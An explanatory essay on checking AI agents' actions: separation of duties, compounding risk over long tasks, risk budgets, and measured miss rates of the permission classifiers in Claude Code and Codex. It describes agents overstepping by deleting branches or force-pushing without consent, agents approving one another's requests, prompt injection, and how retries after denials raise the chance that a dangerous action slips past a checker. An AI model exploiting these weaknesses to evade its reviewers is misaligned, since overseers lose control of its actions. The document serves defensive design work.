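Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, which is the best reason to expect a model to catch mistakes in its own kind of work. A logic puzzle with 50 true-or-false values has about a million billion possible solutions, but anyone can check one of them by going through the conditions. A programmer may need hours to write a correct program, but a reviewer can prove a program wrong with a single input that makes it fail.

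*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI built on this principle. The reviewer is a model trained to check proposed changes to software, and it can read the whole project and run the code. The paper reports that a GPT-5 reviewer with this access caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the change. The trained reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to alter the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

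Review can still be useful when the reviewer shares the author's weights, as the Codex reviewer does with the model that writes the code. A reviewer that can run the program also gets evidence that the author may not have had when writing it. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) similarly found that correction based on outside sources gave steadier gains than correction by the model alone.

These figures show that many of the reviewer's comments are useful, but not how many problems it misses. In a separate test on problems people had already found, the reviewer caught fewer in Codex's code than in human code. Trębacz and colleagues also chose to miss some problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a noisy reviewer. That is sensible when a person reads the comments and decides. If a system treated the absence of comments as permission to run the code, those misses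 would become wrongly allowed actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

Checking is easiest when the criteria are explicit and the evidence is available, as with logic puzzles, code that has good tests, and facts recorded in a database. Authorisation often meets neither condition. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent can write the delete command in seconds, but working out what the user meant is harder. A reviewer has to work that out again from the same four words, with no test to run, because only the user knows what they meant.

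The reviewer may also have to notice that a permission is missing, since the conversation contains no statement that the user did *not* agree to deletions on the server. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that models had more trouble spotting a missing step in an argument than a contradiction or an invented claim. Missing permissions may be similarly hard to spot, although the experiment didn't test them.

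Some of the models that checked agents' work against lists of requirements accepted partial evidence as if it were complete. A permission system that made this mistake could treat a request to "clean up" as consent to delete from the server. Other models added requirements that nobody had set, which would block legitimate work in a permission system.

Some authorisation questions are easy to answer, though. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a grant, which gives an agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, which is an explicit confirmation of a sensitive action. If the user wrote "local branches only", a reviewer can compare the command with those words. If she pressed a button to approve the deletion of eleven named branches, ordinary software can look up the record. A system can therefore make authorisation easier to check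 by having users state it more precisely. When the request stays vague, the only external check is to ask her.

### Ruling on one's own request

Even if an agent's self-check were right 99.9% of the time, there would still be a security objection to letting it grant permission. An access rule is supposed to limit what a subject can do even if the subject is mistaken or someone else has gained control of it. When the agent decides whether the rule permits its own request, the rule limits the agent only while the agent applies it correctly. If it misapplies the rule, it can do whatever its credentials allow.

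The 99.9% figure doesn't answer this objection because it describes past decisions and puts no limit on the next one. Suppose a prompt injection convinces the agent that the user wants every branch deleted. The same false belief leads the agent both to request the deletion and to approve it. Nearly all wrong requests in this situation pass the check, so by Bayes' rule a pass is almost no evidence that a request is right. Self-checking also violates Anderson's requirement that the reference monitor be tamperproof, because anyone who can influence the agent can influence its verdict.

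Organisations have long had the same problem with people, and they handle it through separation of duties, which means that no one person controls every step of a sensitive process. For example, the clerk who prepares a payment can't also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the idea to accounting and notes that NIST's catalogue of security controls includes it. The rule applies even to honest and careful clerks, so its protection doesn't depend on knowing which clerks those are.

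Some recent designs for agents enforce this separation in software. *ContextNest* (2026), a system that controls which documents agents may rely on, can prevent even senior reviewers from publishing versions they wrote. The server enforces the rule, so nobody can avoid it by altering the program on their own computer. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, an agent may edit the file that controls how a program is built, but only a person can approve the new version. The approval contains a hash of exactly what that person read, so any later edit cancels it. An agent can pass permissions to other agents it starts, but it can't give them more than it has or grant itself any. A different model, which has no tools, judges any risky action an agent proposes.

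Separation can fail if agents are able to approve one another's requests. An agent that can't approve its own deletion might ask a second agent to approve it and return the favour later, which *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* treats as self-approval in disguise. To prevent this, the system has to choose the reviewer, and the agent must have no way to instruct it or change the policy it applies. (What a reviewer should see of the agent's own reasoning is a separate design question.)

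Giving two copies of one model separate roles doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes, since both can misread a request in the same way. A reviewer from another company might avoid that mistake, but it wouldn't help if the agent could ignore its verdict. A dangerous action needs approval from a reviewer that the agent can't control and that has evidence or abilities the agent lacks.

An agent still does not need someone else to approve every edit. If an organisation's policy lets it change any file in a project folder, it can choose its own edits, because someone else has already granted the permission.

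A self-check can also safely stop an action, since an agent that blocks itself gains no authority. Even with the lax check, a failure raises the chance that the output is wrong from 10% to 40%. If the agent doubts that the user meant the server, the system should hold the deletion and ask her. If the agent concludes that she did, the system still needs a reason other than the agent's own check to allow the deletion.

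## How do small errors add up over a long task?

Even a reviewer that the agent can't control tends to judge one action at a time, and a long task may involve hundreds of actions. Each action can look acceptable while the whole task is much riskier than any single action.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A user sends an agent two messages, one containing unreleased revenue figures and the other asking for a press release based on them. The agent then tries to send an outside service a request that draws on both messages. The policy forbids this if either message is sensitive. A classifier gives a 0.45 chance that the message with the figures is sensitive and a 0.25 chance that the other is. Both are below the system's threshold of 0.50, so the request goes out.

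But the policy depends on whether *at least one* message is sensitive. If the two are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or 0.59, which is above the threshold. If nobody knows how they are related, the chance could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70. It is 0.45 if the request for a press release is sensitive only when the figures are, and 0.70 if the two are never sensitive together. A system that must keep the chance below 0.50 therefore has to block the request.

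Lowering the threshold for each message is a crude fix. With two messages, a threshold of 0.25 keeps the total risk at or below 0.50. With 100 messages, the threshold would have to be 0.005, so the system would block a request because of one message with a risk of 0.01, even if the other 99 were certainly harmless.

### When errors share a cause

How fast risk grows depends on whether the errors have a common cause. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, and it deletes eleven from the server. If there is a 5% chance that she meant only the branches on her laptop, there is a 5% chance that all eleven deletions are unauthorised because of that one misunderstanding. Treating the deletions as eleven independent 5% risks would give a 43% chance of at least one unauthorised deletion.

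If each of 11 branches has an independent 1% chance of now belonging to a colleague, the chance that at least one does is 10.5%.

The table shows the chance of at least one unauthorised action when each action has a 0.1% risk of being unauthorised. In the earlier example, an irreversible deletion could run without a further check if its risk was below this level.

| Actions | Same error every time | Independent errors | Worst case |
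|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 100% |

Judging each action separately can still be reasonable if each does separate damage. Expected losses add up the same way whether or not the errors are related, so comparing each action's expected loss with the cost of a check still gives the lowest average total. But this rule doesn't limit the total, and it can miss harm from a combination of actions. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes one agent reading a phone number from the user's contacts and another then writing it into calendar notes. Either step may be fine alone, but together they can move private data somewhere the policy doesn't allow.

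### Following sensitive data through a task

Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the probabilities until the agent tries to send something out, and only then compare the combined risk with a threshold. In their main example, an employee asks an agent to redact a.txt, combine it with b.txt, copy the result to res.txt and send that to an outside vendor.

The system starts with facts, each with a lower and an upper bound on its probability. A classifier can supply the bounds on the probability that a file is sensitive. An engineer can set an upper bound on the redaction tool's failure rate by counting its failures on labelled cases and taking the upper end of a Clopper-Pearson interval. To keep the example simple, each fact here has a single probability: 0.9 that a.txt is sensitive, 0.2 that b.txt is sensitive, and 0.1 that redaction fails.

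Next, the system applies rules for how each operation passes on sensitivity:

| Operation | The new file is sensitive if |
|---|---|
| Copy | the original is sensitive |
| Merge | at least one of the originals is sensitive |
| Redact | the original is sensitive and the redaction fails |

Other rules mark a new file as certainly clean or certainly sensitive. The rules are written in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from facts and if-then statements.

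As the agent works, the system connects these facts and rules in a derivation graph, which records everything each file's sensitivity depends on. Here the graph shows that res.txt is sensitive if a.txt is sensitive and the redaction failed, or if b.txt is sensitive.

### The worst case over all correlations

If the three facts are independent, the redacted copy of a.txt is sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Merging it with b.txt produces a file that is sensitive with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

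To find the worst case without assuming independence, the system solves a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Let *x* be one complete way the facts could turn out, and let *μ*(*x*) be its probability. The system finds the values of *μ* that maximise

*R* = the sum of *μ*(*x*) over every *x* in which the outgoing file is sensitive

The values of *μ* can't be negative and must add up to 1. Each starting fact must have a total probability within its bounds, and any combination that breaks a rule, such as a clean copy of a sensitive file, must have probability 0. This set of probabilities gives the worst case for res.txt:

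| a.txt sensitive | Redaction fails | b.txt sensitive | Probability | res.txt sensitive |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.10 | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.20 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 0.60 | No |
| No | No | No | 0.10 | No |

The three facts still have probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, but res.txt is now sensitive 30.0% of the time. Redaction fails only when a.txt is sensitive, and never when b.txt is sensitive too, so no two causes of a leak occur together. An organisation that blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more would stop this one, but a system that assumed independence would let it through.

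A difference of 2.8 percentage points is probably smaller than the error in the 0.9 estimate. The independence assumption matters much more when safety depends on several things not failing together. If an agent runs a redaction tool with a 10% failure rate twice on the same file, independence implies that both runs fail 1% of the time. But if the tool misses the same data each time, both runs fail 10% of the time.

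*Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. In its simplified model of heart disease, which uses illustrative numbers, a patient with chest pain has a 0.07% chance of the disease if the test results are treated as independent. The chance is 1.5% to 2.1%, at least 20 times as high, if the known link between the results is included. The paper's system, Praline, reports a range because partial knowledge of how facts are related often doesn't determine a single probability.

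An exact linear programme soon becomes too large to solve. With *n* true-or-false variables, it has 2^*n* unknown probabilities, more than a billion when *n* is 30. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore also use an approximation called a semidefinite relaxation, which tracks only the probability that each variable is true and the probability that each pair is true together. For 30 variables, these fit in a symmetric table with 496 distinct entries.

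The entries must meet some mathematical conditions that hold for every real probability distribution. The table for the true worst case meets them, so the highest risk among all the tables that do is at least the true worst-case risk. It may be higher, because some of these tables don't match any real distribution. If this approximate risk is below the threshold, the true worst-case risk is too.

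### How well the approximation works

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the relaxation on 197 sequences of shell commands from InterCode-NL2Bash, 377 agent runs from ATBench, and six Praline tasks, which check whether cryptographic software might leak secrets through shared processor registers. The InterCode sequences don't send data anywhere, so the team added a final transfer to each.

They compared it with three other methods. Praline also computes worst-case bounds, but uses a slower search. A Monte Carlo method runs 10,000 simulations in which all the facts are independent. A deterministic method rounds each probability to yes or no before applying the rules. They reported the deterministic method's results at the cut-off where it performed best.

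The table gives results for a risk limit of 0.5. "Caught" is the share of cases with a worst-case risk above the limit that the method blocked, and "precision" is the share of blocked cases whose worst-case risk was above it.

| Method | InterCode: caught / precision | ATBench: caught / precision | Praline tasks: caught / precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Semidefinite relaxation | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
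| Praline | 100% / 97.9% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Monte Carlo | 70.2% / 100% | 91.9% / 100% | 81.0% / 100% |
| Deterministic | 70.2% / 100% | 95.0% / 100% | 14.3% / 100% |

At limits of 0.2 and 0.8, the relaxation still caught everything, with a precision of at least 98.3%. It was faster than Praline on InterCode, averaging 221 milliseconds against 1,015, and on ATBench, averaging 303 against 7,227. It was slower on the Praline tasks, averaging 1,927 milliseconds against 330.

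These scores measure how closely each method matches the exact worst case, not how many leaks it prevents. For InterCode and ATBench, Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier bounds and redaction failure rates at random. They also left out tasks with more than 12 starting facts and rules combined, because the exact answer would have taken too long to compute. The results therefore provide little evidence about long tasks, where small errors can add up the most.

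The Monte Carlo results also make independence look worse than it is. Those simulations drew each fact's probability from between its bounds, while the worst case uses the upper bound. When the simulations used the upper bound, the share caught on InterCode rose from 70.2% to 83.0% at a limit of 0.5, and from 60.0% to 95.8% at a limit of 0.2.

Assuming independence can also cause needless blocks. In another version of the InterCode test, all the input files were positively correlated, so they tended to be sensitive together. At a limit of 0.2, only 60.6% of the Monte Carlo method's blocks were right, compared with 98.2% for the relaxation, which could account for the correlation.

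That kind of information becomes more useful as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive. Without that information, the worst case is a 100% chance that at least one file is sensitive, while if the files are independent, the chance is 64%. Knowing that two facts are positively correlated also lowers the worst case. For the two messages, it would fall from 0.70 to 0.59.

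The method also needs a rule for everything the agent runs. Copying a file is easy to describe, but agents often write and run new programs, and nobody can specify in advance how each one will handle data. If a rule is wrong or missing, the calculated risk can be too low.

### If attackers can change the failure rates

The guarantee assumes that attackers can't affect how often the checkers fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest this could be true if the checkers process only trusted input or are robust to manipulation, but they don't test either condition.

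It is hard to ensure that an agent reading web pages and emails receives only trusted input. In the paper's own threat model, an attacker can influence the data the agent receives, which a classifier or redaction tool may then have to process.

Suppose an attacker can make redaction fail every time. If the other two facts are independent, the chance that res.txt is sensitive is 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18, or 92%. If they are not, it could be as high as 100%. The system would still report 30% because its calculation still uses a redaction failure rate of 0.1.

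A designer could set the upper bound on failure to 1 for any checker that processes untrusted text. The guarantee would then hold, but only because the system would treat the checker as useless. The system would block the transfer in the file example, and it would probably block a lot of ordinary work, as Rahman and colleagues' recalibrated thresholds did.

The assumption is more plausible when nobody is attacking and the agent is doing ordinary work. Even then, an agent that keeps revising a blocked action may eventually find a version that the checker wrongly allows.

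### Trying again after a denial

When the permission classifier in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. Anthropic designed it this way so that a mistaken block would lead to one retry instead of ending the whole session. But this may also give the agent more than one chance to take a dangerous action.

Suppose a checker misses 17% of the actions it should block, the rate Anthropic measured for its own classifier on overeager actions. If the agent tries three times and the checker makes the same error each time, the chance that a dangerous action gets through stays at 17%. If the errors are independent, it is

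1 − 0.83³ = 43%

If nobody knows how the errors are related, the chance that a dangerous action gets past the checker at least once in three tries could be as high as 3 × 17%, or 51%. It reaches 51% only if no dangerous action gets past more than once. That seems unlikely, but it might roughly describe a checker with a different blind spot for each version of a request.

These figures assume that the agent repeats the dangerous action after every denial, although Anthropic tells it to look for a safer path instead. If it repeats the action only half the time and the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that the action gets through is 27%. OpenAI, whose Codex agent has a similar reviewer, reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. The other cases aren't all dangerous, since the agent may fail or stop.

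Sharma and colleagues found that Claude Code's classifier almost always repeated its verdict on an identical request, so resending one probably adds little risk. A reworded or redesigned request gives the classifier more opportunity to make a different mistake.

Prompt injection tests show how much retries can matter in practice. They measure how often an attack succeeds against an agent, not how often a permission classifier misses an action, but both raise the question of how errors add up over repeated attempts. The table combines figures from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat with calculated success rates that assume attempts are independent. The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

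| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Success within all attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

For the first 10 or 15 attempts, the measured rates are at least two-thirds of what independent attempts would give. After 100 or more, they fall far below that, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others and most of the attacks that still fail are in those situations. If a permission classifier behaved similarly, the chance of at least one error in three tries would be closer to 43% than to 17%.

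A system can reduce the effect of retries by taking earlier denials into account, which a classifier that treats each request as new does not do. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 41% of the blocked actions were actually bad. If the agent resubmits a blocked action in another form and the check allows it, the chance that the action is bad is about 10%, assuming the two verdicts err independently. The chance is 0.7% for an action that passed the first time. If a reversible edit is allowed only when the risk is below 5%, an edit that passed on a retry would need a further check.

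### Caps on denials

Claude Code and Codex both limit how many times an agent can be denied. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops after three denials in a row or 20 in a session and falls back to manual approval, or ends the process if no person is available. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

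A limit of three consecutive denials is useful when an agent keeps trying to get past the same obstacle. If errors are independent, it caps the risk from a run of consecutive dangerous attempts at the 43% calculated above. But in Codex anything other than a denial resets the count, so an agent that does harmless work between blocked actions may never reach the limit.

The agent is then limited only by the larger caps, which are loose. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, there is an 84% chance that at least one of ten dangerous attempts gets through, and a 98% chance with 20 attempts. The real figures are lower if the classifier repeats its verdicts, but these caps seem better suited to stopping a stuck agent than to preventing a single serious mistake.

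A tighter cap would interrupt more legitimate work. If a checker wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate actions, a session with 400 reviewed actions will average 20 false blocks and may reach Claude Code's session cap even if the agent did nothing wrong. A cap based on how dangerous the denied actions were would make more sense, because one attempt to delete a production database should probably end a session sooner than 20 attempts to install a harmless package.

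### A risk budget for the whole session

A cap on denials doesn't limit the risk from actions that the system *allows*. With a session budget, the system adds up that risk and stops the agent, or asks a person, before the total passes a limit. Cheng and colleagues gave each reader of classified documents a personal budget of this kind.

In the simplest version, each allowed action's probability of being unauthorised counts towards a limit on total risk. With a limit of 1%, an agent could take ten actions with a risk of 0.1% each. The chance that any of them is unauthorised is then at most 1%, however the errors are related, provided that each probability is right given everything that has already happened. Allowing for the worst case makes very little difference here, because the limit would also permit only ten such actions if the errors were independent.

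When some errors would cause more loss than others, the budget can limit total expected loss. At a 1% risk of error, the reversible edit from the earlier example would add 0.2 to the total and the irreversible deletion would add 10, so the agent could make many edits but would soon have to ask before deleting anything.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give extra weight to rare disasters. Before each action, their system generates several possible outcomes, estimates a cost for each and calculates a risk score from the worst ones. The action must satisfy

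risk score ≤ total budget − cost of the steps so far

A risky step leaves less room for risk in later ones. Measuring risk by the worst outcomes can give a much higher figure than averaging over all outcomes. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 and otherwise causes none, its average loss is 10, but the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is 200.

With Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, the system cut the success rate of attacks hidden in material the agent read from 45.5% to 14.0%. The best of the other defences tested on these attacks cut it to 34.5%. With Qwen2 72B, also from 2024, the system barely beat the best alternative, at 17.1% against 17.5%. The amounts counted against the budget come from hand-written rules and a language model's ratings, so a budget of a given size doesn't correspond to any known probability of harm.

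Other designs track what an agent has done without adding up probabilities. *SafetyDrift* (2026) records the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions so far can be undone. An agent that requests network access after reading passwords is in a different state from one that makes the same request after reading only public pages.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) limits things that are easy to count. It points out that an agent with permission to restart a service could keep it offline by restarting it repeatedly, even though each restart is allowed. The system takes any limits on totals from the user's request, such as a maximum number of emails. It also records how many tool calls, changes and tokens similar past tasks needed, and sets a threshold for each at the 95th percentile of those records. When the agent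 is about to pass one of these thresholds, the system holds the action, asks the agent to reconsider, and then raises that threshold by half.

The table shows what happened on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, as Du and colleagues switched on one control after another.

| Controls in use | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Limits on single actions, from the request | 22.4% | 59.4% |
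| + totals from the request | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| + allowlist of tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| + thresholds from past tasks | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Both kinds of total reduced successful attacks, although the thresholds from past tasks seem to have made some legitimate work fail. On telecoms tasks from another benchmark, those thresholds left the rate of successful attacks unchanged at 6.4%. When Du and colleagues used attacks optimised against their system, the rate rose to between 12.0% and 15.7% for the two automated methods. Most of the successful attacks exploited tool descriptions, which Du and colleagues had assumed were trustworthy, and protecting the descriptions brought the rate down to 1.2%.

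Counting can also restrain an agent that nobody is attacking. In one test, a web page the user had asked for was missing, and unprotected agents then did something unsafe, such as looking through other addresses, in 83.3% of runs. The best of the other defences cut this to 25.0%. Du and colleagues' system cut it to zero, and agents still completed every error-free task.

Setting a risk budget in real probabilities takes much more evidence than setting a threshold for one action. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that a clean record on single attempts isn't evidence about a long campaign. If an agent makes 100 dangerous attempts, keeping the risk that any gets past the checker to at most 1%, however the misses are correlated, requires a miss rate of at most 0.01%. By the rule of three, supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 dangerous test cases without a miss.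 The paper's formula requires less evidence when harm depends on several rare steps all succeeding, but a mistaken deletion can do harm in one step. An organisation without that much evidence can still limit the number of deletions in a session.

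## How well do deployed permission classifiers work?

Any estimate of how risk builds up over a long task starts with a miss rate for a single action. For the classifiers that programmers use every day, most published miss rates come from the companies that built them: Anthropic, for auto mode in Claude Code, and OpenAI, for Auto-review in Codex. In both products, a model decides whether to approve actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. The products differ in which actions the model reviews and what it can read before deciding.

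### Auto mode

Auto mode has three tiers, which Anthropic described in March 2026. The first is an allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as tools for reading files and searching text, plus any narrow rules the user has added. The second lets the agent create and edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can inspect and undo those edits with version control. Everything else goes to the third tier, the classifier, including shell commands, requests to websites, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

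The classifier is a language model that follows a long, mostly fixed prompt. It first checks the action against more than twenty blocking rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's work. It then looks for a listed exception, and finally considers whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so auto mode blocks the branch deletion.

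The classifier works in two stages because reasoning carefully about every command would be slow and expensive. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs without further review. If it blocks the action, the model gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer is final.

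Claude Code can also pass part of a job to another agent, called a subagent, and the classifier checks this handoff in both directions. The outgoing check is necessary because the subagent receives its task as if a user had written it, so every later check would treat the task as authorised even if the main agent had invented it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case a prompt injection took it over. If the review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's output with a warning attached, so the protection depends on the main agent acting on the warning.

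A separate scanner checks whatever the agent reads for planted instructions, and it too only adds a warning. After a block, the agent can retry until it reaches three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

### Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox where, by default, it can read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands without asking anyone. To do anything else, such as reaching a website, it has to request approval. With Auto-review switched on, a second Codex agent approves or denies the request. OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since it leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged.

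*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for making the reviewer a separate agent. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should run. A separate model call also makes the approval policy easier to test, monitor and improve.

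The argument fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that models are lenient towards their own actions, although two similar models can still misread something in the same way. In April 2026 the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to do little reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and working out what the user wanted, so OpenAI presumably gave up some accuracy to make the reviewer faster or cheaper.

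They illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| – approved | 713 |
| – denied | 7 |

Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests. The snapshot is only illustrative, and the proportions depend on how an organisation sets up the sandbox.

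In this example the sandbox alone handles 93% of the actions, so much of the system's safety depends on a fixed rule about where the agent may work. That rule can't stop a harmful action inside the permitted folder. If the backup in the test by Qu and colleagues had been inside the sandbox, the agent could have deleted it without Auto-review examining the deletion. Auto mode sends shell commands to its classifier even when they affect only the project folder, so the classifier could have checked the deletion.

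A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The request then goes back to the reviewer, which takes the approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### What the reviewer can read

The two companies made nearly opposite choices about what evidence to give the reviewer.

| Material | Auto mode | Auto-review |
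|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's tool calls | Yes | Yes |
| What the tools returned | No | Yes |
| The agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| The agent's private reasoning | No | No |

Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes tool results because prompt injections arrive in them. If a web page contains an instruction to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier doesn't receive the page and only has to detect that the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent.

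Anthropic also compared this design with two alternatives on its collection of overeager actions. When the classifier could also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own account of events. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested. Anthropic doesn't give figures for either alternative, so it's hard to say how much the choice matters.

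The design of auto mode's classifier makes some honest mistakes harder to catch. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. If the agent listed the owners of eleven branches before deleting them, OpenAI's Auto-review could detect a colleague's name in the list, while auto mode's classifier would have only the delete command to judge by. But text that an attacker planted in the list could also influence Auto-review directly.

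By August 2026, Anthropic had partly filled this gap. The classifier now receives the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine. This seems a sensible compromise, because ordinary software collects these facts and the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of them.

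### The developers' own figures

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | False-block rate, real calls | Miss rate, real overeager actions | Miss rate, invented data leaks |
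|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage, which uses more reasoning, clears about 95% of the legitimate actions that the first stage flags, so there are far fewer needless blocks. It also makes the dangerous kind of mistake somewhat more often, because it clears about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage flags.

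The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use and also the least certain. It corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30% for the true miss rate (Clopper-Pearson method). This interval may be approximate, because the first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The interval for the invented leaks is narrower, about 4% to 7%, because there were 1,000 cases.

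Neither interval accounts for how Anthropic chose the cases. The set of 52 contains only overeager actions that somebody noticed. If unnoticed actions are harder for a classifier to recognise, the real miss rate is higher than 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the classifier treated this as consent to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the work. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the next one. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

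The classifier's task is easier when the user states a limit. In August, Anthropic described an internal case in which someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked it. The classifier could compare the command with the words "read-only", which set a definite limit, unlike "clean up".

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, a miss rate of 9.7%. The invented cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. The miss rate is lower than the estimate for auto mode but well inside that estimate's interval, so the two figures don't show that Auto-review misses less. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many cases they used, so readers can't calculate an interval for Auto-review.

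Their results for prompt injection depend heavily on how cases are labelled. Auto-review denied 99.3% of cases that involved running an outsider's code, leaking secrets or uploading data, but only 90.2% when they added destructive deletions and data tampering. They explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because it rated them as not serious enough. Researchers often agreed, so some of those misses may be labelling errors.

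Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. If every human approval was right, its false-block rate on these requests is about 0.9%. The real rate is lower if staff sometimes approved requests carelessly.

### How many blocks are right?

Most of the actions that auto mode blocks may be legitimate, even though its false-block rate is only 0.4%. The table shows what would happen if 100,000 actions reached the classifier and its March error rates applied.

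| Actions that are dangerous | Dangerous: blocked | Dangerous: missed | Legitimate: blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

The uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects the last column. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, 19% of blocks would be correct at a miss rate of 8%, and 15% would be correct at a miss rate of 30%. But the miss rate does determine how much harm gets through, because 8 of the 100 dangerous actions would run at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one.

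Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to real work. Anthropic says its set of overeager actions is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to record it, which suggests that such actions are rare. Benchmarks give much higher rates, but their tasks invite overeager actions and they count whole runs, which may contain many actions. According to Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, Qu and colleagues recorded overeager behaviour in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The range was 0.2% to 4.5% with OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing. Whether most of a classifier's blocks are correct could therefore depend on the product it is used with.

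OpenAI's snapshot suggests that legitimate actions may account for most denials there too. If Auto-review wrongly denies 0.9% of legitimate requests, 720 legitimate requests would produce about 6.5 false denials, and the snapshot has seven denials in total. OpenAI may have used the same rate to construct this illustrative snapshot, so the match is only weak evidence.

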